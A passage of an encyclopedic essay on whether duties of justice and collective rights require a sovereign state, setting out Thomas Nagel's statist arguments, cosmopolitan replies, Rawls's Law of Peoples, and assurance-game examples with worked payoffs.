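# Whether justice and collective rights can exist without a sovereign state

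## The question and the terms it needs

Statism, in political philosophy, is the view that people owe each other full duties of justice only if they live under the same sovereign state. Cosmopolitanism is the opposing view that principles of justice ultimately apply among all human beings, whatever state they live in. The modern dispute goes back to 1971, when the American philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* and confined its principles to a single society. The best-known statist contribution is Thomas Nagel's "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). A related question is whether a people without a state can hold rights, and whether humanity as a whole can, such as a right not to lose control of its own affairs to artificial intelligence.

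Suppose Ruth, in Hamilton, Ontario, and Inés, in Honduras, are equally poor. They have the same income after adjusting for prices, their housing is equally bad, and each has an illness that a cheap drug would cure. A well-paid engineer in Toronto hears about both of them. What may each demand of him, and on what grounds?

Statists and cosmopolitans mostly agree that the engineer ought to help both women, because they are in severe need and he can help with little sacrifice. This is a humanitarian duty, which people owe to anyone in severe need and which depends on how badly off the person is in absolute terms. Under it, he owes Inés exactly as much as he owes Ruth. But Ruth also pays Canadian taxes and obeys Canadian laws, and the engineer votes on both. She can ask him why the rules they share leave her worse off than him, and giving her pills would not answer that question. Statists think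 that only Ruth can ask him this as a matter of justice. Cosmopolitans think that Inés can too, since the country of one's birth is as much an accident as the family of one's birth. Nagel rejects their conclusion but grants that this thought has considerable appeal.

### What makes a duty one of justice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* starts from a definition in the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law: justice is the will "to render to each his due". A person can demand what is due to her, whereas she can only beg for charity, and whoever withholds her due wrongs her. Others may usually force people to fulfil duties of justice. This makes enforceability a good sign of justice but a poor definition of it, because there are exceptions both ways. A father who divides presents unfairly among his children treats them unjustly, though nobody may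 force him to divide them fairly. In an extreme emergency, it may be right to force people to do what humanity requires of them but justice does not.

It matters in practice which kind of duty the engineer has, because charity means giving away what is one's own. If Inés had a right to the money all along, he could not be generous with it. *Justice, Charity, and Disaster Relief*, by the political theorist Laura Valentini, applies this distinction to three earthquakes. After the one in Haiti in January 2010, a commentator complained about the talk of charity and told people to ask "What is Haiti owed?" Valentini found no comparable complaint about the help given to New Zealand and Japan after their 2011 earthquakes. She argues that justice forbids undermining the conditions people need to lead autonomous lives. She concludes that, if certain plausible factual assumptions hold, relief for Haiti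 was mostly a matter of justice and relief for the other two countries was not. Haiti and its donors have no common government, so on her account a duty of justice can cross a border.

### A minimum and a gap

Nagel distinguishes humanitarian duties, which depend on the absolute level of a person's need, from duties of justice, which depend on how the conditions of different classes of people compare and what causes the inequality between them. His subject is socioeconomic justice, which is fairness in how institutions distribute income, opportunity and status.

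For example, suppose a person needs 10 units of income a day to avoid severe deprivation, and two people could live under any one of four sets of rules.

| Rules | Poorer person | Richer person | Poorer person's shortfall from 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 12 | 100 | 0 | 88 |

Under an absolute standard, which requires that nobody fall below the minimum, B, C and D are equally acceptable and only A fails, even though everyone there has the same amount. Under a comparative standard that requires strict equality, A and B pass and D is the worst of the four. Most comparative standards are less strict and rule out only gaps that nobody can justify. The gap of 16 under C may be justifiable, because the poorer person has 14 there and would have 10 under the equal rules of B. The gap of 88 under D is harder to justify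 to the poorer person, who would have more under C.

Suppose the poorer person under D is first Ruth and then Inés. At 12 units, neither still has a humanitarian claim. On the statist view, Ruth can still object that Canada could have adopted C, but Inés cannot make that objection to Canadians. Nagel accepts this result. His "political conception" is the view that a shared state creates duties of justice and is not merely a tool for meeting them. He writes that if the poorest societies reached a decent minimum, this conception would not support even a general humanitarian demand for redistribution. He remarks that this makes the view very convenient for people in rich countries, but that its convenience does not make it false.

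The world Nagel was writing about fell far short of that minimum. He cites figures from a 2002 book by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, in which about 20 per cent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day and more than 45 per cent on less than two, while the 15 per cent in high-income economies averaged 75 dollars a day. Nagel thinks such facts are so grim that justice may be a side issue. He calls his own question less morally urgent than the humanitarian one, though philosophically harder.

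### Two theses about the state

A sovereign is an authority that makes the rules for a territory and has the final power to enforce them. Canada and Honduras each have one. The two countries can sign a treaty, but no body above them can rewrite it or compel them to keep it. People easily confuse the thesis that duties of justice need a sovereign with the thesis that a group can hold rights only if a state constitutes it.

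Nagel argues for a restricted version of the thesis about duties. He allows that justice in a broad sense includes standards for the conduct of war and for the most basic human rights, and that some of these have won international recognition. He sets war crimes and crimes against humanity aside to discuss socioeconomic justice. On his view, a general who massacres foreigners does wrong whether or not a world government exists, but claims to equal citizenship, equal opportunity, or public policy that corrects an unfair distribution depend on a common sovereign. These claims, he says, rest on associative obligations, which a person owes only to those with whom she stands in a particular relationship. Nobody has to enter that relationship, just as nobody has to marry and have children.

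Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, divides the position into three claims that a critic can attack separately: that egalitarian justice applies only between people under a common coercive structure, that at present only the nation-state is coercive in the relevant way, and that citizens have no obligation to extend their associative obligations beyond their state. Lowry thinks that Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, two of Nagel's critics, cast serious doubt on the second claim, and he himself argues against the third.

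Justice could need a state in two senses. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, distinguishes an existence condition of justice, which must be in place before any demand of justice arises, from an instrumental condition, which is a means of meeting a demand that arises anyway. Marriage is an existence condition of a spouse's duties. A court is an instrumental condition after a car crash because, as Valentini points out, the victim has a right to compensation before any judge decides how much each culprit must pay. The state is at least an instrumental condition of a fair system of taxes and schools for millions of people, since nothing else could run it, and Nagel himself says that cosmopolitans, too, would require a global sovereign for global justice. Statism requires the stronger claim that the state is an existence condition. If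 that is true, Canadians and Hondurans, who share no state, have no duties of socioeconomic justice to each other, and nobody need regret it. If the state is only an instrumental condition, the lack of common institutions is itself a defect, and justice requires people to build them where they can. The answer determines the scope of justice, that is, the set of people who have claims of justice on one another.

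The thesis about groups concerns rights, and a right can take several forms. A claim-right is one matched by a duty that another party owes to the holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of an employee's right to her wages, which is equivalent to her employer's duty to pay her. A claim-right can also hold against everyone, as a child's right against abuse does. Nagel believes that some rights, including bodily integrity, free expression and freedom of religion, hold against everyone whether or not people share a state. He calls them "prepolitical human rights", a phrase reproduced in Pomona College's class notes *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018). Inés holds these rights against the engineer, Canada and everyone else.

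All of these belong to individuals. A collective right belongs to a group as a whole, not to each member separately. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, is a nation's right to determine its own affairs. Ruth has her right to vote only as a member of a group, but it is not a collective right, because an official who turns her away from the polling station wrongs her, not the Canadian electorate.

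Those who think a group needs a state before it can hold such a right presumably reason that a state gives a population offices, courts and a way of making decisions, so that there is somebody to hold the right. But if group rights existed only by law, nobody could protest that a legal system had failed to recognise one. People also speak of the Kurds as one nation although they have no state, and they thought of the Poles the same way during long periods without independence.

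One can hold either thesis without the other, so even if Nagel is right about distribution, collective rights remain an open question. Somebody might agree with him that only fellow citizens owe each other fair shares and still think that conquering a stateless people wrongs them as a people. Nagel leaves room for this view when he writes that no individual or group may deny pre-political rights to any other individual or group, though he mentions groups only in passing and offers no theory of group rights. Conversely, a cosmopolitan who takes individuals to be the only basic units of morality could hold that the whole world owes Inés a fair share, while denying that the Hondurans or the Kurds have any rights as a group.

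### Rawls, inside and outside one society

Both sides of the argument about distribution draw on Rawls. His theory is about the "basic structure" of society, meaning the main political and social institutions and how they fit together, assign basic rights and duties, and divide the advantages of cooperation. According to Abizadeh, the parts Rawls names are the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy, and the family.

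One of his principles for judging a basic structure is the difference principle, which says that social and economic inequalities are just only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Of the four sets of rules in the table, only C satisfies it, because the poorer person gets 14 under C and less under each of the others. The principle applies to institutions such as tax and property law, not to particular transactions. Abizadeh treats it as comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice classifies it as neither comparative nor non-comparative, because applying it means comparing possible sets of institutions rather than different people's shares. The classification makes little difference to Ruth, who can object to having 12 because 14 was possible, an objection that a fixed minimum would not give her.

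Rawls meant this for one society only. Between states he proposed, in 1971, principles close to the international law of the day, with no principle of distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), many readers found this hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, which opposed unearned advantages of birth but seemed to exempt one of the largest, nationality. Charles Beitz (in 1979) and Thomas Pogge (in 1989) extended Rawls's domestic principles to the world. Beitz argued that global economic and political interdependence already amounts to a scheme of social cooperation. Rawls had imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, and Beitz concluded that they should not know their nationality either. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency",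 like race, gender and class, and later built his own theory on the charge that the global order harms the poor. Brian Barry doubted that trade amounts to social cooperation. He observed that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistory, and nobody supposes that this made them partners in a single enterprise with duties of fair play.

Rawls's answer was *The Law of Peoples* (1999). It lists eight principles for relations between peoples, including independence, the keeping of treaties, non-intervention, respect for human rights, and a duty to assist peoples whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime. The difference principle is not among them. Unlike that principle, the duty of assistance ends once it meets its target, which is for every society to be "well-ordered", with decent working institutions of its own. A gap like the 88 in the table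 may then remain permanently. Assistance need not be mainly money, because a society can be rich in resources and still have failing institutions.

Rawls defends the cutoff partly on the empirical claim that a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, and partly out of respect for what each people decides about saving, education and population. The second reason looks weak where individuals had no say in those decisions. Rawls counts some undemocratic societies as well-ordered, so a person can end up poor because of policies she had no part in choosing.

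The peoples in Rawls's list hold something like collective rights, including rights to independence and self-defence. But they are organised political bodies with a territory and a monopoly on legitimate force, so the list does little to establish such rights for the Kurds. On distribution, Nagel takes Rawls as his model of the political conception but goes further. Rawls keeps a moral law between peoples, and later philosophers with similar views, such as Michael Blake and Mathias Risse, keep some principles of international justice. Nagel allows that there may be standards beyond the state, but he thinks they do not fully count as justice.

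## Nagel's first argument: just institutions need a sovereign to enforce them

Nagel starts from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) describes a "state of nature" in which people live without any government. Nagel accepts Hobbes's claim that there is no justice without a sovereign, but not the beliefs that surround it. Hobbes thought that the rules of justice are those that serve everyone's self-interest when everyone keeps them, and that absolute monarchy is the best form of government. Nagel thinks that the claim about sovereignty holds even for people who reject both beliefs, because almost any conception of justice depends on large numbers of people coordinating what they do. His argument runs as follows:

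1. Justice, whatever its exact content, requires many people to act in coordinated ways over a long time, through lasting institutions.
2. A person acting alone cannot do her part, and has little reason to try, unless she has assurance that her conduct belongs to a scheme that others keep to as well.
3. In a large population, only a legal system can give this assurance, with a central authority that makes the rules and a monopoly of force to back them.
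4. So the institutions that justice requires can exist only under a sovereign.
5. Only the working of such institutions can be just or unjust.
6. The world has no sovereign. So there is no such thing, at present, as global socioeconomic justice or injustice.

Critics mostly attack the claim that only a sovereign can give assurance (step 3) and the claim that nothing counts as just or unjust until the institutions exist (step 5).

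### Why goodwill is not enough

Nagel argues that just institutions need a sovereign to enforce them even among people who want to live on fair terms with others, not only among selfish people. Suppose that in a town with no government, Alan and Beth each have the same sum to spend on the sick. Each can put it towards a clinic, which will open only if both pay, or buy medicines with it. If both pay for the clinic, each person's money cures five people. If only one pays, the clinic never opens and that person's money cures nobody. Money spent on medicines cures four people, whatever the other donor does. In the table, the first number is how many people Alan's money cures and the second is how many Beth's does.

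| | Beth pays for the clinic | Beth buys medicines |
|---|---|---|
| **Alan pays for the clinic** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Alan buys medicines** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where Alan and Beth both pay for the clinic and one where both buy medicines, because each does best by matching the other's choice. Both would prefer the clinic, but paying for it is risky. If Alan thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Beth will pay, his own payment will cure 3.5 people on average, so he buys medicines, which cure four for certain. The clinic is the better choice only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that she will pay.

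Neither of them is selfish, so more goodwill would not remove the problem. Suppose Alan became more impartial and counted everyone cured, whoever paid. If he pays for the clinic, ten people are cured when Beth pays too and four when she does not. If he buys medicines, four are cured when she pays for the clinic and eight when she does not. He would need less assurance than before, but he would still have to be at least 40 per cent sure that Beth will pay for the clinic.

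The problem is much worse in large groups. Suppose that the clinic needs a payment from every one of 1,001 residents, and that each thinks every other resident is 99 per cent likely to pay. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 1,000 others will pay is about one in 23,000. Medicines are then the better choice even for a perfectly impartial donor. Few real institutions collapse when one person refuses, but Nagel thinks a few rebels are enough to destabilise a system of justice, even in a community where most people share the same ideal.

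The philosopher Aaron James finds the same difficulty in climate change, in a chapter of *Hobbes Today*, edited by Lloyd (2013). Someone who has already cut her emissions could spend the rest of her income on efficient appliances for herself, her friends and her neighbours. But that money would do almost nothing about warming unless millions of other people made matching choices, while it would certainly help a poor person, so she may be right to give it to the poor person. James adds that the uncertainty can remain even if everyone is conscientious and would do a fair share of any established scheme, because nobody can tell whether their separate choices add up to a scheme.

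A government solves Alan's problem by taxing both donors for the clinic. The tax does not have to work perfectly. If Alan thinks there is one chance in ten that Beth will evade it, his payment still cures 4.5 people on average, which is better than four.

### Whether only a sovereign can give assurance

Alan could also ask Beth what she is going to do. If he trusts her answer, he will pay for the clinic without anyone being forced. A promise can be enough in an assurance game like this one, but not in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. There Beth's promise would be worthless, since she would gain by breaking it, and something like a punishment would have to change the payoffs. Philosophers disagree about which game fits Hobbes. Rawls took the state of nature to be a prisoner's dilemma, while Moehler (2009)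 argues for an assurance game in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*.

If justice is an assurance game, people need enough confidence in each other, and a monopoly of force is only one way to provide it. James argues that an established informal practice is often enough, at least among states with decent motives. His main example is world trade. After two world wars and the ruinous trade policies of the years between them, governments agreed to open their markets while leaving each other room to protect their own workers and build welfare systems. No world government enforced the agreement. Countries came to trust it because the others mostly complied, and the system has lasted for more than half a century. The World Trade Organization now has panels that interpret the rules, and it enforces their rulings by allowing injured countries to retaliate.

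This counts against the claim that only a central power can give assurance, but less than it may seem to. Trade involves fewer than two hundred governments, each of which can compel its own citizens to obey whatever it signs, so the assurance still depends on sovereigns, though not on a single one above the rest. Trade also usually benefits every participating country. A scheme to transfer income from rich countries to poor ones would be different. A rich country that cared only about its own citizens would prefer not to pay, whatever other rich countries did, so for such countries redistribution looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. James's argument avoids this problem only because he assumes that nations want to act morally, and he admits that the countries behind the postwar trade system presumably had mixed motives.

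So extensive redistribution between countries would plausibly need a central power to enforce it, though the assurance game alone does not prove this.

### Sovereigns as gladiators

Hobbes saw that sovereigns relate to each other as individuals do in the state of nature, because no power rules over them. In a passage of *Leviathan* that Nagel quotes, Hobbes compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, since they keep forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. He calls this a posture of war.

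Hobbes did not conclude that kings need a sovereign over them. He says that armed kings protect the industry of their subjects, who therefore do not suffer the misery of individuals without a government. Ruth can work, save and make contracts in Canada although Canada and Honduras have no common ruler. Hobbes thought that people want justice for the sake of their own security and prosperity, and a reasonably strong state gives its subjects both.

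This reasoning has limits even on Hobbes's terms, because an actual war between two sovereigns, unlike the standing hostility he describes, can be as bad for their subjects as anarchy. Nagel objects that most people do not value justice merely as a means to their own safety. Someone who believes that a fair society gives its members equal opportunities may be uneasy that Inés has so much less than a Canadian, even if Honduras is secure. Hobbes's argument does not address this unease, and philosophers who feel it have taken two views of it.

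### Regretting the absence of a global sovereign

Cosmopolitans think that people owe fairness to all other human beings, and that states are instruments for carrying out this duty, but very incomplete ones because each covers only its own territory. For cosmopolitans, in Nagel's words, the existence of separate sovereign states is an "unfortunate obstacle", though perhaps one that nobody can remove in the foreseeable future. Without a global sovereign, they may be unable to call the world order unjust in the strict sense, but they will still think its lack of justice is a defect. If they want equal opportunity in their own society, they would be inconsistent not to want institutions that could provide it everywhere.

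Nagel allows that a cosmopolitan could accept a world federation that kept separate states such as Canada and Honduras. Citizens of each state could have special responsibilities to each other, provided the global system kept those responsibilities from producing large-scale injustice. He compares this with private property inside a just state, where people may spend their own money without constantly thinking about justice because the tax system and other laws correct the overall result.

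On the political conception, by contrast, duties of fairness and equality begin with the state. A global sovereign would create such duties for the whole world, but until one exists, their absence is nothing to regret. Someone who holds this view may still worry about extreme poverty and about unjust governments abroad, and may accept a secondary duty to help other societies build just institutions of their own.

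The two sides therefore agree that global justice would require global sovereignty. The assurance argument cannot decide between them, because a cosmopolitan can accept that just institutions need a sovereign and still argue that the world ought to have one. Nagel does not claim to refute the cosmopolitan view. He finds the choice difficult but thinks the political conception is probably correct, and his case for it rests on a separate argument about citizens as joint authors of their laws.

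### A means, a part or a precondition

Abizadeh's distinctions help to show why the claim that nothing is just or unjust until the institutions exist needs some support beyond the need for assurance. Many followers of Rawls have argued that justice is not global because its primary subject, as Rawls said, is the basic structure of society, and there is no global basic structure. Abizadeh replies that "subject" has two meanings here. It can mean the site of justice, which is the kind of thing that principles of justice govern, such as institutions, rules, or what individuals do. It can also mean the scope of justice, which is who has claims on whom. When Rawlsians say that the difference principle applies to tax law and not to the engineer's Christmas presents, they are talking about the site. This leaves open whether Inés, as well as Ruth, may object to the unfair effects of a tax law.

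To limit the scope of justice, one would have to show that a shared basic structure is an existence condition of justice, meaning that people without one have no claim to justice. It would not be enough to show that the structure is a means to justice, or that it is part of justice itself, which Abizadeh calls a constitutive condition. People who lack an institution that is part of justice still have a claim to it. An impartial judge, for example, is part of a fair trial. If the only judge in town has taken a bribe, the defendant still has a claim to a fair trial, and somebody has to find another judge.

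If justice needs a sovereign to provide assurance, then the sovereign is a means to justice, or at most a part of it. The sick people in Alan and Beth's town have no clinic because the town has no way to collect a tax. It would be odd to tell them that they therefore have no claim to a clinic, or to a government that could build one. On Abizadeh's reconstruction, Rawls also concentrates on institutions because they are a means to justice. Many separate bargains, each fair, can gradually undermine the conditions that made them fair, without anyone noticing or intending it. No workable set of rules for individuals could prevent this, so institutions have to correct the result. This explains why people need a basic structure to treat each other fairly, but it does not follow that people without one have no duty to do so.

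James has a better reason for thinking that a lack of assurance can remove a duty altogether. Two armed strangers who share no language might each have strong but misleading evidence that the other is about to attack. If they fight, both may have acted permissibly, although both wanted peace. What a person ought to do depends on what she can know about other people's conduct, so James argues that justice can require only arrangements that people can be reasonably confident they can set up and maintain together. Nobody has that confidence about a world state, so in his view justice does not currently require one.

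But this does not support Nagel's conclusion. James thinks questions of global justice already exist and concern the rules between countries. The reforms he considers available include a strong international carbon tax and exemptions for developing countries from the global patent system. Those exemptions might well put the drug Inés needs within her reach. He also accepts that research and local experiments could show that other arrangements are workable, and that justice would then require more. His argument limits which institutions people can demand at a given time, but Inés can still demand any within that limit.

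### Justice without perfect enforcement

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects more directly in *Ethics and the Foundation of Global Justice* (2017). Nagel had written that, on Hobbes's view, global justice is "a chimera" without a world government. Sen thinks this misreads Hobbes, who was giving reasons for having a state, not limiting the idea of justice. People must already have some idea of justice to see that a state would help them pursue it. The American Declaration of Independence appealed to inalienable rights as a reason for writing a constitution, and those rights did not depend on the constitution that followed.

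Sen also denies that people need to know what a perfectly just order would look like before they can make judgments about justice. Abolitionists disagreed about what a perfect society would be like and how much of the economy the state should run. They needed to agree only that a world without slavery would be much less unjust than their own. People can make and debate such comparisons across borders, as they did over the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

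Some of this is compatible with Nagel's view. He agrees that people can discover the principles of justice by moral reasoning alone, without a state, but denies that they can do much with them. Without a sovereign, he writes, even well-motivated people have only a pure aspiration to justice, with no practical expression beyond their willingness to support just institutions if these become possible. Sen's point about comparisons counts against this, because a person who cannot establish a just world order may still be able to help change one unfair rule.

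The example of slavery is less helpful to Sen than it looks. Nagel counts freedom from slavery among the basic rights that hold against everyone, and no one needs assurance about her neighbours before she stops owning slaves. Distributive questions are harder because the right thing to do often depends on what other people will do, but some of them avoid this difficulty. Nagel calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers in ways that keep poor countries' crops out of the market. One country could end its own subsidies without waiting for a world government, and some foreign farmers would benefit even if no other country followed. Nagel classes this as a matter of humanity, not justice, but his reason cannot be that countries need a global sovereign to assure them that others will do the same.

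### Whether there is a duty to create a global sovereign

If the sovereign is a means to justice, then people who owe each other justice seem to have a duty to create one. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant held something like this about individuals. James explains that, for reasons of assurance, Kant thought people who share a world need a coercive political authority to "enter a rightful condition". Since Canadians and Hondurans share a world too, the argument seems to require a world state.

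Kant himself did not want a world sovereign. In a passage that Rawls quotes with approval, Kant says that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" and end in anarchy. He preferred separate states, even though they remain in a state of war unless a federation keeps the peace between them. On James's account, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks international law without a central authority can be enough for Kant, since individual states can enforce it at home.

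Nagel also believes in a duty to leave the state of nature, but he thinks its purpose is only to protect basic rights, which a local state can do. People must therefore establish peace and a legal order "with whatever community offers itself" (quoted in Mráz 2010, *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*). Canadians, for example, have met this duty once Canada exists. Nagel writes that everyone may have a right to live in a just society, but "we do not have an obligation to ...".

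His comparison with marriage and children only partly fits this position, because nobody has to marry, whereas Nagel thinks everybody has to live under some state. He needs the narrower claim that people who already have a state are free not to enlarge it, and this depends entirely on whether local states protect basic rights well enough.

Mráz, in a master's thesis at Central European University in Budapest, argues that they do not. Nagel says that basic rights hold against everyone, so Canada must respect the rights of Hondurans, and that a state that actively supports an unjust foreign government commits a secondary offence against justice. Suppose a Honduran mine drives Inés's neighbours off their land and Canada stops buying its ore. If another country buys the ore instead, Canadians bear a cost and the villagers are no better off. Pogge calls the resulting excuse the "sucker exemption":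 nobody has to obey a rule if obeying it will only let others take advantage of her. Pogge criticises governments for using this excuse, but Mráz thinks it will remain plausible as long as no independent authority can assure each country that the others will comply. The reasons that oblige individuals to set up a state would then oblige states to set up a global authority. And on Nagel's own theory, people ruled by the same global authority would owe one another equality.

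This is a good objection to Nagel because it relies only on duties he accepts, but it proves less than Mráz claims. Nagel grants that protecting basic rights across the world may require international institutions "short of sovereignty", and Mráz replies that nothing short of sovereignty would do. The case of the mine does not establish that, because Canada needs only enough confidence that the other main buyers will stop too, and a treaty with inspections and trade penalties might provide it. Whether such treaties work well enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between ore, weapons and carbon. The objection does show that countries have a duty to build whatever common institutions the protection of basic rights turns out to need. If those included a world government, duties of equality would come with it, and Canadians could not object that they were free to stay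 out.

In earlier work (1991), Nagel raised a practical objection to a world state. He argued that people's interests differ so much across the world that, whatever terms a world state set for governing them, some group could reasonably reject those terms. Mráz answers that this is also true of some deeply divided countries, yet few people conclude that those countries should have no government.

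### Power before legitimacy

Nagel ends his article with what he calls a speculation about how global justice might come about. He thinks rich countries want stronger international institutions to deal with problems such as global warming, but stronger institutions would attract demands for democracy and for a fair division of burdens and benefits. Rich countries do not want to owe foreigners what they owe their own citizens, so they keep the institutions weak. Even in Europe, he thinks, the main obstacle to a real federation is that its government would face stronger demands for justice than the various populations are willing to accept.

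Nagel doubts that the demands of justice will lead anyone to create a just global authority. States have usually begun with someone concentrating power for his own purposes, and the people under that power have gradually demanded a say and a fairer share. His example is the United States, whose founders had to protect slavery to get all thirteen former colonies to join. In the Civil War, Lincoln fought to keep the Union's power over the whole territory because he knew that progress towards democracy and justice depended on it. Because that central power existed, Americans could later challenge how the government used it.

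Nagel expects something similar for the world. He thinks global justice will most likely come through global institutions that are plainly unjust and illegitimate but serve the interests of the most powerful states. Those institutions would at least give people something to reform. He does not think conquest can still produce them, as it produced many states, and he leaves open what will.

This is a generalisation from the history of nation-states, and there may be other routes. European countries have pooled some of their sovereignty by treaty, and their national courts apply the rulings of a common European court. Nagel mentions this, but does not think it amounts to sovereignty over Europe. He is right that his forecast does not depend on the choice between the cosmopolitan and political conceptions, but the two conceptions judge the process differently. A cosmopolitan could see an unjust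 world authority as a bad but perhaps necessary stage on the way to the justice that people already owed each other. On the political conception, the authority's arrival would create the demands of socioeconomic justice that it failed to meet, and so would add to the world's injustice. Until then, Inés would have no such claim on Canadians.

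## Nagel's second argument: citizens owe each other equality as joint authors of the law

Suppose Nagel is right that only a sovereign can run a fair system of taxes and schools. Canadians might still owe Hondurans a fair share and merely lack the means to deliver it. To exclude this, Nagel has to show that living under the same state gives Ruth a claim on the engineer that she would not otherwise have. He thinks it does, because she and the engineer must both obey Canadian law and are both, in a sense, its authors. The argument has seven steps:

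1. Some inequalities are arbitrary. They come from things that the people concerned could not control, such as their race, their sex, their natural abilities or their parents' wealth.
2. An arbitrary inequality is not unjust merely because it exists.
3. It needs a special justification if it results from rules that a state imposes by force on certain people and also makes in their name, expecting them to accept and uphold the rules.
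4. Every citizen stands in this relation to the laws of her own state. She may therefore ask her fellow citizens to justify the arbitrary inequalities that those laws produce, and if nobody can, the laws are unjust.
5. Foreigners do not stand in this relation to the laws, however much the laws affect them.
6. Nobody has a duty to enter this relation with people who are outside it.
7. So people owe socioeconomic justice only to their fellow citizens.

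Most of the dispute concerns the claim that force and authorship together create the demand for justification (step 3).

### Different principles for different relationships

Cosmopolitans accuse Rawls of inconsistency because he objects to unearned advantages of birth within a country but not between countries. Nagel replies that this charge relies on what Liam Murphy calls monism, the view that the most basic principles for judging institutions must also apply to people's personal choices. Rawls thought instead that the right principle for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. A well-known example is his case against utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the greatest total of benefits minus harms. That is often a good rule within one life, as when a woman has a painful operation to spare herself years of pain. But a surgeon may not inflict the same pain on one patient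 against her will to spare another patient years of pain, because the patient who suffers gets nothing in return.

Similarly, within a country, the engineer may pay for only his own daughter's piano lessons, but a government may not favor some children over others in its schools. Rawls's principles likewise bind a society's main institutions and leave its members free to pursue their own ends. So Nagel sees no inconsistency in holding that people owe equality to fellow citizens and something less to foreigners.

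He admits that avoiding a contradiction is not enough. Some difference between the two relationships has to explain why different principles suit them. In the surgeon's case, the explanation is that the patients are separate people. Rejecting monism therefore makes statism possible but gives no reason to believe it. Abizadeh also doubts that Rawls's focus on institutions commits him to rejecting monism. If Rawls applied his principles to institutions because this is the most effective way to achieve justice, individuals and institutions could share the same ultimate aim and do different parts of the work.

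### Accidents of birth

If the inhabitants of two valleys have never met, and the farmers in one are richer only because more rain falls there, then on Nagel's view the farmers in the dry valley are unlucky but suffer no injustice. He grants that one might object to any difference in prospects that people cannot control, but he does not think Rawls relied on so general a principle. If a single government ruled both valleys, taxed all the farmers to build a reservoir, and gave most of the water to the valley that already had more, the farmers in the dry valley could object that the law was unjust.

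Many philosophers would agree that inequalities are matters of justice only if social arrangements, and not nature alone, produce them. The political theorist Miklosi (2016) points out in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* that Nagel's view is narrower. If the two valleys traded before they had a common government, and trade made one richer, the inequality would have a social cause but would still not be unjust by Nagel's test.

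The government a person is born under is also a matter of luck. Nagel accepts this and finds it somewhat surprising that one arbitrary distinction, between members and non-members, should determine who may complain about other arbitrary distinctions. A student essay, *An Objection from Moral Arbitrariness* (2016), objects that if luck determines who lives in a society that can offer justice, the aim should be to remove this luck by extending justice to as many people as possible.

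Nagel can point to families. Children are born into their families by chance, yet parents who feed one child well and another badly wrong the one they feed badly. The child next door may eat even worse, but she cannot accuse these parents of dividing their food unfairly. So a boundary can be arbitrary and still limit who owes equality to whom. But states use force to keep foreigners out, and the comparison would help Nagel less if the parents also used force to keep the neighbour's child away from food.

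### Subjects and authors

Most citizens are strangers, so the love that family members usually have for each other cannot explain the duty between citizens. Nagel thinks the state's large effect on its citizens' lives, from birth onwards, is necessary for this duty but not sufficient, because foreign governments can have a large effect too. Consent cannot explain the duty either, because most people never agreed to join their state.

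Nagel settles on what he calls the engagement of the will. A robber would take Ruth's money without caring what she thinks, but when Canada taxes her, it expects her to pay because this is the law, even if she voted against it. It also acts in her name. Nagel credits the philosopher Janos Kis with the observation that citizens must help pay compensation for harms their society has done, even if they personally did none of them. In a phrase that Abizadeh quotes, citizens are "putative joint authors of the coercively imposed system". They are "putative" authors because someone like Ruth may never have influenced a single law. Democracy gives people some influence, but Nagel does not make it a condition.

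Because the laws require Ruth's active support, she has "standing to ask why we should accept them", as class notes from Pomona College quote Nagel. She keeps this standing even though in practice she has to live under the laws whatever the answer. If her fellow citizens could give no answer, their demand for her support would be mere coercion.

Nagel thinks this associative obligation depends on membership being involuntary. A chess club may reserve its best boards for its founders, and a member who dislikes this can leave. Ruth cannot declare herself a non-member of Canada and stop obeying its laws while still living there. Nagel thinks an institution people cannot avoid joining has to offer them better terms than a club does. He thinks citizens must be able to justify the legal framework that permits their transactions and upholds the results, but he does not expect them to treat each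 other as equals in everything. The engineer may hire the cheapest plumber, and a shopkeeper may drive a rival out of business.

It is less clear how responsibility for the laws leads to equality. The teacher who wrote the Pomona College notes agrees with a student who could not see the connection. He suspects that Nagel shifts between two claims. One is that people who voluntarily comply with a society's rules are responsible for reducing its inequalities. The other is that people who have to comply with the rules have special grounds to complain about the inequalities. The suspicion seems justified. The engineer's share in making Canadian law explains why he has to answer for it, but not why he has to answer only to other Canadians, when the same law may also affect Inés.

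### Inés at the border

Nagel faces this difficulty in his example of immigration. Suppose Inés applies to work in Canada, where she could earn five times as much, and Canada refuses. This refusal may matter more to her than any Honduran law ever will. If she tries to enter anyway, guards will stop her by force, and Nagel does not deny that this is coercion.

Nagel nevertheless thinks that Canada need not give her interests the same weight as a Canadian's. Canada enforces its immigration rules against her but not in her name, and does not ask her to accept or uphold them. He writes of foreigners in her position, "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required" (quoted in both Abizadeh and the Pomona College notes). Canadians need only tell her that the rules do not violate her pre-political rights.

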